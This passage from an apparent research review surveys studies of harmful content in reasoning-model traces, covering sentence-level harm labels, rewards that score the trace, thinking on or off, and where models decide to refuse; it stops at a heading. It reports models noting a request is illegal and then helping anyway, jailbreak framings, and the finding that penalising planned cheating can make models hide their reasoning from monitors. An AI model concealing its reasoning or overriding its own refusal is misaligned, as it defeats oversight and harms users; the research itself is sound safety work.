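A single label for a whole trace doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HarmThoughts*, labelled traces sentence by sentence. They used 785 of 1,565 harmful traces and 233 of 452 partly harmful ones, all from four open models. Human annotators labelled 691 sentences to settle the definitions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled all 56,931 sentences.

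Each sentence gets one of 16 labels, which fall into six groups:

| What the model does in the sentence | Example | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Disables safety | Notes that it should refuse, then continues anyway | 2.9% |
| Enables compliance | Assumes that the user has an innocent motive | 2.1% |
| Carries out the harmful task | Gives technical details or plans the steps | 60.5% |
| Conceals harm | Explains how to avoid detection | 3.5% |
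| Preserves safety | Points out a risk or suggests a safer alternative | 8.5% |
| Neutral | Considers what the user wants without deciding | 22.6% |

In the data from Kakkar and colleagues, harm mostly appears more abruptly than they describe. They present it as developing through steps such as suppressing a refusal and finding a justification. For each trace, they examined the five sentences before the first one that carried out the harmful task. In 70% of the traces with such a sentence, the preceding five contained neither a warning nor an excuse.

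In DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B model, about 25% of traces had a step that disabled safety or enabled compliance shortly before the harmful content, compared with 16% in OpenThinker-7B. The count excludes excuses more than five sentences before the harmful content, so the 70% probably overstates how often models comply without any build-up. All the traces came from a harmful pool, so the data can't show whether such steps are rarer when a model goes on to refuse. Still, the result fits Yong and Bach's finding, in their work on self-jailbreaking, that many harmful answers followed a trace with no excuse in it.

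Anyone monitoring or training the trace has to identify the harmful content itself, because checking only for excuses would miss many of these failures. How a sentence is classified also depends on what follows it. A warning that an activity is illegal counts as preserving safety if the model then refuses, but as an empty disclaimer if it goes on to help.

Existing monitors are much better at separating harmful sentences from safe ones than at distinguishing all 16 labels. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations scored above 0.85 out of 1 on the first task. On the second, the best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.56, and a small Llama model that Kakkar and colleagues trained for the task scored 0.64.

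### A reward that includes the trace

Latif and colleagues used a broad judgment of this kind to train VibeThinker-3B. For a harmful request, the judge grades the answer and the trace separately from 1 (no substantive harmful help) to 5 (complete help). The reward is

$$r = 0.75 \cdot \frac{5 - g_{\rm ans}}{4} + 0.25 \cdot \frac{5 - g_{\rm tr}}{4}.$$

A response that refuses in its answer (grade 1) after working out most of a harmful plan in its trace (grade 4) earns 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.81. A reward based only on the answer would give it a full 1, so the model would earn nothing more for changing the trace. A clean trace (grade 1) followed by a mostly harmful answer (grade 4) earns 0.44.

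The penalty for a harmful trace is mild. A refusal after the most harmful possible trace still gets a reward of 0.75, and making the answer one grade more harmful lowers the reward as much as making the trace three grades more harmful. A response with no final answer gets zero. For harmless requests, the reward depends only on how helpful the answer is, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

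The training method, ESPG, tests small random changes to the model's weights, unlike ordinary RL. At each step it makes 30 copies of the model with different changes, scores each copy on ten requests, and moves the model towards the changes that scored higher. It also pulls the weights back towards their starting values to preserve what the model learned earlier. During training, Latif and colleagues used a system prompt with instructions to refuse harmful requests, which gave the model more safe responses to learn from. They removed this prompt for the test.

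They trained on only 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests, then tested the model on 200 new harmful requests with eight responses to each.

| | Harmful, answer only (%) | Harmful, whole output (%) | Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, the model VibeThinker-3B came from | 12.3 | 10.5 | |
| VibeThinker-3B | 16.6 | 15.4 | 93.0 |
| After ESPG | 10.4 | 9.9 | 92.5 |
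| After the same training without the pull towards the starting weights | 14.9 | 13.8 | 91.5 |
| After RL with the same reward | 16.4 | 15.2 | 88.0 |

ESPG made the model about as safe as the one it came from, and the model solved one fewer of 200 mathematics problems after the training. The improvement in whole-output safety is too large to be due to chance in the choice of test requests. But Latif and colleagues trained only one model with each method, used the same judge for training and testing, and didn't measure over-refusal.

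We also can't tell from the experiment whether scoring the trace helped. All three trained models had the same reward, and two barely improved, so the reward alone wasn't enough. Latif and colleagues never trained a model without the trace term. They didn't report the either-part rate after training either, so we don't know whether leaks became rarer or the model refused more often. The RL comparison is even less direct, because that run used 1,000 requests and a different amount of training.

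Other methods set different requirements for the trace. In *SAVeR$^2$*, half of the reward is for identifying every key risk in the request and half is for keeping harmful content out of the trace. The model must not discuss specific materials or steps, even in private reasoning. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) uses a form of DPO to make the reasoning safer. In one of its examples, a user asks how to remove watermarks from copyrighted images. A model trained on SafeChain recognises the problem but still discusses methods that might work, while the model trained with the new method turns to refusing and suggesting lawful alternatives.

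Developers can also change the trace without further training. Li, Hou and colleagues pushed the activations of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B model towards those typical of safe responses, but only for the safety principles that seemed relevant to the request. On about 2,000 requests, unsafe traces fell from 354 to 197 and unsafe answers from 360 to 203. The model kept 97.7% of its average accuracy on three general tests.

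### Whether developers should train the trace

The argument for removing harmful content from traces is strongest for open models. Anyone who runs one can read the whole trace, including any harmful instructions the model wrote before refusing in its answer. Li, Hou and colleagues add that applications may store traces in logs or pass them to other tools. DeepSeek's training of R1 is consistent with this view, since its safety reward covered both the trace and the answer.

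Penalising harmful content in the reasoning trace may teach the model to hide its reasoning instead of changing its behaviour. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that penalising a model for openly planning to cheat could lead it to keep cheating without writing the plan down. A developer who reads traces to catch misbehaviour would then lose a useful warning.

OpenAI took this side with its open models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company put no direct optimisation pressure on the traces, which users can see in full. It advises developers to filter or summarise the traces before showing them to their applications' users. This approach seems to rule out rewards that score the trace, but not supervised training on example traces, which deliberative alignment uses.

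Filtering works when a developer controls what users see. It doesn't stop someone who downloads the model and reads the trace, and a clean trace offers limited protection against that person too. OpenAI acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune a released model to get around its refusals. In *TRACE* (2026), a set of tests for reasoning models, the ordinary Qwen3-8B was asked how to get around drug detection. It outlined methods in its trace and then refused. A version with its refusal behaviour removed gave the instructions in both the trace and the answer.

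Cleaning the traces of an open model mainly keeps harmful details from people who use the model as released. The benefit depends on how useful the leaked details are, which a severity score measures better than a count of unsafe traces. If the developer of a closed model already hides or summarises the trace, cleaning it brings much less benefit and carries the same risk of losing a warning.

A reward might remove dangerous details from the trace and still leave the model's intentions readable. The *SAVeR$^2$* reward is a step towards this because it requires the model to name the risks in a request but leave out the methods. To test this, researchers would need to train the same model with and without a trace reward and compare how often a monitor reading the traces catches misbehaviour. Latif and colleagues measured harmful content and mathematics accuracy, but not whether the traces still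 reliably indicated what the model would do.

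## Thinking switched on, switched off, shortened and lengthened

Researchers who compare a reasoning model with a chat model usually change both the weights and the presence of a trace. Some models allow a cleaner test because they have a thinking mode, a setting that turns the trace on or off without changing the weights. With other models, researchers can start the response with an empty trace, which forces the model to answer at once. They can also cut a trace short or stop the model from ending it.

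### The same weights with and without a trace

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif and colleagues gave 1,636 harmful requests from AILuminate and SORRY-Bench to four sizes of Qwen3, with thinking on and off. Their main judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified each final answer as harmful or not. As a check, they also used Llama Guard 2 on the AILuminate requests and SORRY-Bench's own judge, which rates whether a response fulfils the request.

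| Qwen3, thinking off → on (%) | Harmful, main judge | Harmful, Llama Guard 2 | Fulfilled, SORRY-Bench judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1 → 52.8 | 20.1 → 33.3 | 68.8 → 82.8 |
| 1.7B | 31.7 → 40.8 | 9.3 → 21.8 | 50.6 → 72.8 |
| 4B | 16.4 → 18.9 | 4.3 → 10.1 | 31.3 → 53.2 |
| 8B | 18.3 → 20.0 | 3.6 → 9.1 | 37.1 → 58.6 |

Thinking made all four models less safe. By the main judge's verdicts, the drop in safety was statistically significant in the three smaller models and narrowly missed significance in the 8B model (p = 0.0535). The 8B result is weak evidence that larger models are unaffected, because the drop was much larger by the other two judges' verdicts.

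The size of the effect is therefore much less certain than its direction. SORRY-Bench's judge has a looser standard than the main judge. It counted 23.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's responses to the SORRY-Bench requests as fulfilling them, while the main judge found 5.5% of the answers harmful. If SORRY-Bench's judge also read the traces, as it did for some reworded versions of the requests, that would raise its thinking-mode figures further.

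Thinking mode made little difference when the requests were reworded in the most effective of 20 ways. The Qwen3 models fulfilled 93% to 95% of these reworded requests with thinking off and 98% to 99% with it on.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora tested four models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B) on 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones. They included the harmless requests to check whether a model that seemed less safe had simply become more willing to answer everything. They chose harmful requests that models find hard to refuse, mostly adversarial ones from WildJailbreak. Each model answered every request 32 times with a reasoning trace and 32 times without one. Four safety classifiers voted on whether each answer was a refusal, and the majority of the 32 answers in each condition decided the outcome for that request.

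The outcome was the same with and without a trace for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the set. Where it changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. With a trace, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. Thinking seems to have shifted how willing each model was to answer without making it better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

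A majority vote can hide smaller changes. If a model refuses a request in 15 of 32 answers without a trace and in 2 of 32 with one, both count as compliance. Ri and colleagues therefore also measured the average change in the refusal rate and reached much the same conclusion, with a mild exception for Phi-4-Reasoning.

### The chat and reasoning branches of OLMo 3

OLMo 3 allows a different kind of controlled comparison, because its Instruct (chat) and Think (reasoning) branches share a base model and its developers released a version of each after every training stage. Latif and colleagues tested all the 7-billion-parameter versions.

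| Harmful answers (%) | SORRY-Bench: Instruct | SORRY-Bench: Think | AILuminate: Instruct | AILuminate: Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 39.0 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| After SFT | 3.0 | 8.9 | 4.8 | 13.8 |
| After DPO | 5.3 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 18.2 |
| After RL | 3.9 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 15.3 |

Think gave more harmful answers than Instruct at every stage, but far fewer than the base model. The gap between Think and Instruct was already there after SFT and was smaller after RL than before, so RL doesn't seem to have caused it.

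We can't attribute the gap to reasoning alone, because the developers trained the branches on different data and with different objectives. Instruct may have had better refusal examples, for instance. Ri and colleagues found that Olmo-3-7B-Think complied with more harmful requests when it wrote a trace than when it didn't, so the trace probably accounts for some of the gap. But they used harder requests, so we can't tell from their result how much of the gap the trace explains.

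For the same family, the developers also made five models by applying RL directly to the base model, using a different kind of training problem for each. Their rates of harmful answers on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% after training on instruction following to 55.7% after training on general requests. Training on mathematics changed the rate only slightly, from 39.0% to 35.1% on SORRY-Bench and from 35.4% to 39.2% on AILuminate. This agrees with Cho and colleagues' claim that RL on problems with checkable answers leaves refusal intact, although the base model had little tendency to refuse before this training. The wide range across the five models suggests that what a model is trained on matters more than whether it learns to reason.

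### Shortening the trace or removing it

The largest effects come from DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled versions. Jiang and colleagues tried three ways of controlling the trace without any training:

- ZeroThink starts the response with an empty trace.
- LessThink supplies a short trace stating that the request needs little thought.
- MoreThink stops the model from ending its trace, sometimes adding a word such as "Wait", until it has tried to stop ten times or has written 10,000 tokens.

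All three made the models safer than normal reasoning did, and ZeroThink worked best.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, measured both the benefit of removing the trace and its cost in accuracy.

| Trace on → off (%) | Harmful, StrongREJECT | Harmful, WildJailbreak | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Accuracy, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 70.9 → 3.1 | 79.6 → 24.8 | 89.8 → 77.7 | 50.0 → 19.3 |
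| Distilled Llama 8B | 32.3 → 3.6 | 71.1 → 27.0 | 87.4 → 70.2 | 40.0 → 14.0 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 53.7 → 0.5 | 66.8 → 14.5 | 91.8 → 76.2 | 56.7 → 21.1 |

The exact rates depend on the judge. GPT-4o-mini judged these answers and gave the Llama model a rate of 32.3% on StrongREJECT with the trace on. In another of the paper's experiments, DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge and the rate was 52.9%. But a fall of 29 to 68 points on StrongREJECT is too large to be a judging error. The loss of accuracy is also large, so a developer couldn't simply leave the trace off in a model meant for mathematics.

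These models refuse harmful requests surprisingly well without a reasoning trace, given that they have no documented refusal training. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to an instinct for safety, which describes the behaviour but does not explain it.

The distillation data may be the source. If DeepSeek-R1 often refused with an empty trace and reasoned when it complied, the distilled models would have learned to associate an empty trace with refusal. ZeroThink would then work partly by cueing refusal, and it should also increase refusals of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues compared the two settings only on harmful requests and reasoning tests, so we can't tell from their results whether it did. The cue can't be overwhelming, though, since the models still solved at least 70% of the MATH-500 problems.

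Chen and colleagues also limited the trace to lengths from 1,024 tokens down to fewer than ten. On StrongREJECT, the rate of harmful answers fell fairly steadily as the limit decreased. On WildJailbreak, it stayed high at every limit down to 32 tokens and dropped sharply only when the trace was almost or entirely gone. A few dozen tokens of reasoning are apparently enough for an adversarial framing to take effect.

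This result helps address whether the 500-token limit that Yong and Bach set on the trace in their work on self-jailbreaking exaggerated the loss of refusal. If harmful answers to StrongREJECT requests become more common as the trace grows, the short limit probably didn't exaggerate the loss, and may have understated it.

The natural length of a trace is much weaker evidence. Jiang and colleagues found that unsafe responses tend to be longer than safe ones, but a model that decides to refuse has little left to write. The length could be a result of complying rather than a cause, so only experiments that control length can show its effect.

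### Forcing the trace to run longer

In the DeepSeek models, harmful answers were rarest with no reasoning trace, most common when the trace ran to its natural length, and less common again when MoreThink forced the model to keep reasoning. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning lets the model review its trace and detect the harm.

Ri and colleagues found less benefit. They cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its natural length, and in other runs blocked the token that ends the trace so that the model had to continue. Up to the natural length, models generally complied more with both harmful and harmless requests the longer they thought, except GPT-OSS-20B, which became more cautious. Extending the trace past its natural length barely changed behaviour.

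The way each method lengthens a trace may matter. MoreThink can insert "Wait", which prompts the model to reconsider, while Ri and colleagues only prevented the model from stopping. The two studies also used different models. Forcing 10,000 tokens of reasoning may have made the output of some DeepSeek models too confused to be useful for harmful requests, which a safety classifier would record as an improvement.

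### Harm that the model has to infer

More reasoning clearly helped in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, the test in which the harmful goal is scattered in fragments. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues ran it on GPT-OSS-120B at its three reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model writes in its trace. They counted a response as safe unless the judge gave it the highest harm score, so some responses counted as safe may have been partly harmful.

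| GPT-OSS-120B, safe responses (%) | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surrounding text | 72 | 91 | 92 |
| 64,000 tokens of surrounding text | 12 | 40 | 63 |
| Reported across all lengths | 27.0 | 64.6 | 80.4 |

The overall figure for low effort can't be a simple average of the three lengths tested, because the figures for two of them, 72% and 12%, would make that average at least 28%. The figures for each length are a better guide, and they show the same trend. Going from low to medium effort helped more than going from medium to high, although high effort more than doubled the length of the reasoning.

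GPT-OSS-20B behaved similarly with 16,000 tokens of surrounding text. As its average trace grew from 311 to 1,949 and then 3,884 characters, its share of safe responses rose from 7% to 60% and 76%. Fu and colleagues also sorted the failures by type. The model put the pieces together without recognising the result as harmful in 72.7% of responses at low effort and 13.0% at high effort. The share of responses in which it gave a warning and then helped anyway fell less, from 20.3% to 10.0%.

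Simple confusion doesn't explain the failures. When the researchers replaced the harmful goals with harmless ones of the same structure, GPT-OSS-20B worked out at least 95% of them. When the harmful request appeared word for word in the text, the model gave a safe response at least 99% of the time, even with 64,000 tokens around the request.

### Deployed models

The companies behind the most widely used models don't usually release the weights, but some services let outsiders switch thinking on and off. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), by a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, tested several such models on 120 plain harmful requests and a separate set of jailbreak prompts.

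| Harmful answers, thinking off → on (%) | Plain requests | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 → 5.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.3 → 26.7 | 34.4 → 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.3 → 32.5 | 75.0 → 33.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4 gave about 7 harmful answers with thinking on and about 9 with it off, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference for DeepSeek-V3.1 on plain requests is just as small.

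Turning thinking on changed Gemini 2.5 Flash much more, and in opposite directions on the two prompt sets. The model gave harmful answers to 39 plain requests instead of 22, and more than half of the increase came from a single category of 20 requests. On the jailbreak prompts, its rate of harmful answers fell by more than half. Either set alone would have supported a confident but misleading conclusion about whether thinking makes this model safer.

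All three models date from 2025 and have successors. In the team's single run of a Gemini 3 Pro preview with thinking on, the model gave harmful answers to 6.7% of the plain requests and 3.1% of the jailbreak prompts. Rates this low leave much less room for thinking mode to make a difference.

### Why the direction varies

How easily a model can recognize the harm explains part of the disagreement. When a request is plainly harmful, a model with some refusal training can often refuse at once, and a trace mostly adds chances for it to switch to complying. The distilled Qwen 7B model, run without a trace, gave harmful answers to only 3.1% of StrongREJECT requests, so thinking could have improved at most that share of the outcomes and made the rest worse. With the longest texts at low effort, only 12% of GPT-OSS-120B's responses were safe, so almost any change was likely to be an improvement.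 Gemini 2.5 Flash also fits this pattern, since it improved on the set where it had been doing badly and got worse on the other.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-0.6B gave harmful answers to 47% of requests without a reasoning trace and still got worse with one. Ri and colleagues also gave all four models the same requests, and GPT-OSS-20B moved in the opposite direction from the others, so something about the models themselves must matter too.

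The most plausible explanation is what safety training taught each model to do in its trace. OpenAI used deliberative alignment for GPT-OSS-20B, which trained it to check requests against a written policy. Models that learned to reason mainly from mathematics and code were trained to reach an answer instead. Some safety training doesn't seem to be enough, since Olmo-3-7B-Think learned to refuse most of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench but still complied more when it wrote a trace.

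But the evidence for this is thin. GPT-OSS-20B is only one of four models, and it differs from the others in many ways besides its safety training. Fu and colleagues varied reasoning effort only in GPT-OSS models, so their experiment can't separate the effect of a hidden goal from the effect of OpenAI's training. Running the same test on Qwen3 with thinking on and off would help separate them. If thinking made Qwen3 safer on hidden goals, the main factor would be the type of request. If it made Qwen3 less safe, the main factor would be the training.

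### How safety training changes the trace

Safety training can change how long a model reasons, and different methods change it in different ways. RAPO, one of the training methods that Ri and colleagues tested, rewards a model for matching the amount of safety analysis to the risk of the request. Kim and colleagues' RL-trained model learned to write longer traces for some kinds of harmful request than for others. Chen and colleagues tried to remove the trace entirely for harmful requests and keep it for all others.

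Their method, PreSafe, takes advantage of how well distilled models refuse without a trace:

1. A safe model, such as a distilled model with its trace off, responds to a set of requests. A small classifier learns to predict which ones it refuses.
2. The classifier gives each training request a probability of refusal.
3. The reasoning model trains on immediate refusals of harmful requests, and on full traces and answers for harmless ones.
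4. At the same time, a temporary extra layer reads the model's activations for the request, before any trace, and predicts the probability of refusal. Training adjusts the model so that this prediction matches the classifier's.

The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\rm task} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\rm align},$$

where the first term covers step 3, the second covers step 4, and λ, set to 0.5, controls how much the second counts. The developers discard both the classifier and the extra layer after training, so the finished model runs as before.

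| Distilled Qwen 7B, harmful answers (%) | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.0 | 64.4 |
| Immediate refusals only (λ = 0) | 11.2 | 53.6 |
| Full PreSafe | 5.4 | 18.8 |

Immediate refusals alone were enough for most of the plain requests but did little against the adversarial ones, where most of the improvement came from the extra signal about the request. The refusal rate on 500 ordinary harmless instructions rose from 4.0% to 11.4%.

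Chen and colleagues show that the 7B model can learn to refuse without reasoning, which an earlier result had seemed to rule out. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on refusals with empty traces and saw almost no change on plain harmful requests. Chen and colleagues used about 5,000 harmful requests instead of 1,000 and a learning rate 40 times higher, though with LoRA, which usually needs a higher rate. Either difference could explain why their training worked.

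The accuracy scores also give indirect evidence that the model kept its traces on mathematics problems. In a version of PreSafe that used the refusals the model gave without a trace as the teacher, the 7B model scored 90.7% on MATH-500 and 46.0% on the 2024 AIME. Before training, it had scored 89.8% and 50.0% with its trace, and 77.7% and 19.3% without it. If safety training had taught it to skip the trace on mathematics, its scores should have fallen towards those it got without a trace. They stayed close to those it got with one, so the model almost certainly kept reasoning.

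The distilled Qwen 32B model scored only 52.2% on MATH-500 after fine-tuning on empty traces. It may have started to close its trace too early, but that alone may not explain so low a score. The smaller 14B model scored 76.2% with no trace at all, and skipping the trace shouldn't take a larger model below that. The 32B model may also have written shorter solutions or refused some problems. On the AIME it still scored 52.5%, far above the 14B model's 21.1% without a trace, which suggests that it went on reasoning about many of the harder problems.

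Accuracy is only a rough substitute for measuring length, because a model could write half as much and still solve the same problems, or solve fewer without writing any less. Researchers could check directly whether a method shortens reasoning only where its developers intended by counting the tokens in the trace before and after safety training, separately for harmful, harmless and mathematical prompts.

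## Where in its reasoning a model decides to refuse

Removing or shortening the trace can change whether a model refuses, so the request alone doesn't always determine the outcome. Four studies have looked for the point where the outcome is decided, and their answers seem to conflict. Yamaguchi and colleagues find that much depends on which trace the model happens to write. Ri and colleagues, in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, can usually predict the outcome from the first token of the trace. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, also point to the first token, but they describe a failure there that chat models don't share. Yin, Leong and colleagues, in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, place the failure at the very end of the trace.

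### Different traces for the same request

A language model picks each token partly at random, so it can write many different reasoning traces for one request. Yamaguchi and colleagues had four models write five traces for each of 2,446 harmful and borderline requests, and then five final answers from each trace. The StrongREJECT evaluator scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

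For each request, they compared the standard deviation of all 25 scores with the average standard deviation of the five scores from a single trace. If a request had two traces, and every answer from one scored 0 while every answer from the other scored 1, the standard deviation would be 0.5 over all the answers but 0 within each trace, so the choice of trace would account for all of the variation. If both traces led to an even mix of 0s and 1s, the standard deviation would be 0.5 both overall and within each trace, and the choice of trace would account for none of the variation.

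| Average over all requests | Distilled Llama 8B | Distilled Qwen 7B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance score | 0.621 | 0.645 | 0.484 | 0.228 |
| Standard deviation, all answers | 0.212 | 0.230 | 0.105 | 0.045 |
| Standard deviation, answers from one trace | 0.108 | 0.118 | 0.065 | 0.003 |

Holding the reasoning trace fixed removes nearly all the variation in GPT-OSS-20B, but only about half in DeepSeek's two distilled models and 38% in Qwen3-8B.

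Part of this reduction would appear even if the trace did not influence the answer, because five answers often miss a rare outcome that 25 would include. If every answer had a 4% chance of full compliance regardless of the trace, the average standard deviation would be about 0.15 over 25 answers and 0.08 over five. The averages for the distilled models are therefore weaker evidence than they appear to be.

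Individual requests give much better evidence. For each model, there were some requests where the answers split almost evenly overall, but answers from the same trace almost always agreed. If each answer were a coin toss, all five answers from a trace would agree one time in 16, and this would happen for five traces in a row about one time in a million. For these requests, the answer must depend on the trace.

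To find out where in the trace this happens, Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 of these split requests for the distilled Llama model and 32 for GPT-OSS-20B. They cut each trace after every sentence and had the model finish the trace and answer ten times from each cut. In the Llama model, the ten answers often agreed after the first sentence, while in GPT-OSS-20B agreement grew gradually over the whole trace.

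Small differences in the first sentence can change the score a lot. For one request about identity theft, two openings with almost the same meaning led the Llama model to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 runs each. The paper gives the openings for six requests in full. Nine of these openings mention that someone is asking for the harmful content, and none of the nine led to an average score above 0.07. Perhaps mentioning that the request comes from someone else prompts the model to evaluate it.

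The same openings had broadly similar effects on the distilled Qwen model. Both models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses, and Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the link between openings and outcomes came from DeepSeek-R1, which they did not test.

GPT-OSS-20B may decide more gradually because OpenAI trained it to reason about a safety policy in its trace. But it is also a larger model, and it was tested on different requests. It refuses most plainly harmful requests every time, so the requests it refuses only some of the time tend to be borderline. One of its printed examples asks for a social media post in favour of banning surrogacy, while the Llama model's examples include a request for help with fraud. Any model might take longer to decide on an ambiguous request.

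### Predicting the outcome from the first token

Ri and colleagues ran four models once on each of 2,500 harmful and 6,750 harmless requests. They trained a probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict from a model's activations at the first token of the trace whether the model would refuse in its final answer.

The result is an AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen response that ends in refusal than to one that ends in compliance. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two refusals score 0.9 and 0.6 and two compliant responses score 0.7 and 0.2, the refusal has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

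The probe's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95. When Ri and colleagues turned its scores into yes-or-no predictions, its average accuracy on refusals and compliant responses was 76% to 88%. A classifier that saw only the text of the first token did little better than guessing, so the predictive information is in the model's internal state, not the token's text. Most of this information appears just before the trace starts. Probes on earlier parts of the request predicted the outcome poorly, and their performance rose sharply over the last few tokens.

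The trace could still affect many outcomes despite this result, because the test compares different requests, with one response to each. A probe can score well just by separating the requests a model nearly always refuses from those it nearly always answers. Suppose a model always refuses 30 out of 100 requests and always answers another 30. The outcome of the other 40 depends entirely on the trace, and half of them end in refusal. A probe that only sorts the requests into these three groups would have an AUROC of 0.92, even though it couldn't predict the outcome for any of the 40.

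High scores for the probe are therefore compatible with what Yamaguchi and colleagues found. Before a model writes its first token, its internal state is the same every time it receives the same request, so any difference in how its responses end has to come from the tokens it writes afterwards.

Probes also work partway through a trace. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested s1.1 models and two of DeepSeek's distilled models in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*. Their probe could use the activations after 20 sentences to predict whether the model would give a safe answer up to 50 sentences later.

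The probe also did better than methods that use the text of the trace. For s1.1-7B on StrongREJECT, its F1 score was 69, against 52 for the best text-based method. F1 combines the share of safe answers that a method finds with the share of its "safe" predictions that are correct. In a smaller test, seven computer science graduate students who read the traces did worse than the probe. In one example, s1.1 wrote in its trace that a request was illegal and that it shouldn't answer, and then gave the instructions anyway.

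### How much changes after the start

To test whether the rest of the trace matters, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces for each request and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length. From each cut the model had to give its final answer at once, eight times. If *q* is the share of those answers that refuse, the disagreement among them is

$$4q(1-q),$$

which is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was already below 0.2 at the 20% mark in all four models, and it fell further as the traces grew. They conclude that a trace mostly continues in the direction in which it started.

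The measure compares answers from the same cut, so it doesn't show whether the outcome changes between cuts. If all eight answers comply at the 20% mark and all eight refuse at the 80% mark, the disagreement is 0 at both marks even though the outcome has reversed. The experiment on trace length does show some change, since three of the four models generally complied more the longer they thought.

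Two differences between the groups' methods also affect the result. Yamaguchi and colleagues let the model finish its trace after each cut, so later reasoning could still change the outcome. They also picked requests whose outcome varied, while Ri and colleagues averaged over all requests, most of which probably have a stable outcome.

Ri and colleagues have more direct evidence from traces in which the model seems to reverse its decision. They sampled four traces for each of 500 requests, and three language models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the traces, depending on the model, switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance at least once. For each switch, they had the model write 100 final answers from the point before it and 100 from the point after it.

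Between 71% and 92% of the switches in the model's text made no statistically significant difference to how often it refused. Ri and colleagues call these switches performative. In about three quarters of all switches, the model's answer was already nearly settled, since at least 95% of the answers generated from the point before the switch agreed.

The estimated share of performative switches is probably somewhat too high. With 100 answers on each side, a rise in refusals from 50% to 60% would usually not count as significant. Labelling mistakes would also add switches with no effect, and all three labellers agreed on only 64% of sentences. Still, most visible changes of mind seem to have little effect on the answers. The few switches with a significant effect moved the answers towards the new leaning 87% to 98% of the time, so later reasoning can occasionally change the outcome.

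### A drop at the first generated token

Yang, Yu and colleagues compared three of DeepSeek's distilled models with chat models of the same size from the same families. They first identified the attention heads that matter most for refusal in the chat models. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. From the effect of removing these heads, they derived a refusal direction *v* for each of the model's *L* layers. The refusal score at token *t* is

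$$S(t) = \frac{h_1(t)\cdot v_1 + h_2(t)\cdot v_2 + \dots + h_L(t)\cdot v_L}{L},$$

where each *h* is the activation at token *t* in the numbered layer. A higher score means that the activations point more strongly towards refusal.

While the models read a harmful request, the reasoning models' scores stayed fairly close to the chat models'. At the first generated token, the chat models' scores remained high but the reasoning models' dropped sharply. Yang, Yu and colleagues call this onset refusal collapse.

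The collapse is the amount by which the gap between the two models' scores widens at that token, divided by the average absolute value of the four scores involved. If the chat model's score stays at 4 while the reasoning model's falls from 3 to −1, the gap grows from 1 to 5, the average absolute value is 3, and the collapse is 4/3, or 133%. Over 100 harmful requests, the collapse averaged 189% for the Llama pair, 100% for the 14B Qwen pair and 20% for the 7B Qwen pair. The 7B pair is a poorer match because DeepSeek made its 7B model from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics.

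It's unclear how much this drop reveals about refusal, because the first token starts the reply in a chat model but the trace in a reasoning model. A chat model's first token is often the "I" of "I'm sorry", while a reasoning model's is nearly always "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model goes on to refuse. A low refusal score at that point may only reflect that the model has started to reason.

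Two other results in the paper support this reading. The distilled Llama model's score also drops at the first token on harmless requests. In the model's later layers, "Okay" and "Alright" displace words such as "Sorry" whether or not the response ends in refusal.

The experiments in which Yang, Yu and colleagues changed the first token are more convincing. When they made the model start its trace with the single word "Safety", its harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell sharply:

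| Harmful compliance rate (%) | Distilled Llama 8B | Distilled Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal trace | 37.4 | 49.2 |
| Trace starts with "Safety" | 4.5 | 20.1 |
| Trace starts with an eight-token safety phrase | 10.5 | 24.6 |
| Refusal direction added at the first token | 7.4 | 15.0 |

The start of the trace therefore has a large effect on the outcome. But this doesn't prove that the collapse causes the harmful answers, because "Safety" also gives the trace a new subject. Trying an unrelated first word would show how much of the effect comes from replacing "Okay". The models may also have become more cautious about everything, since the Llama model's over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 5.2% to 22.4% with the eight-token phrase.

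### A drop at the end of the trace

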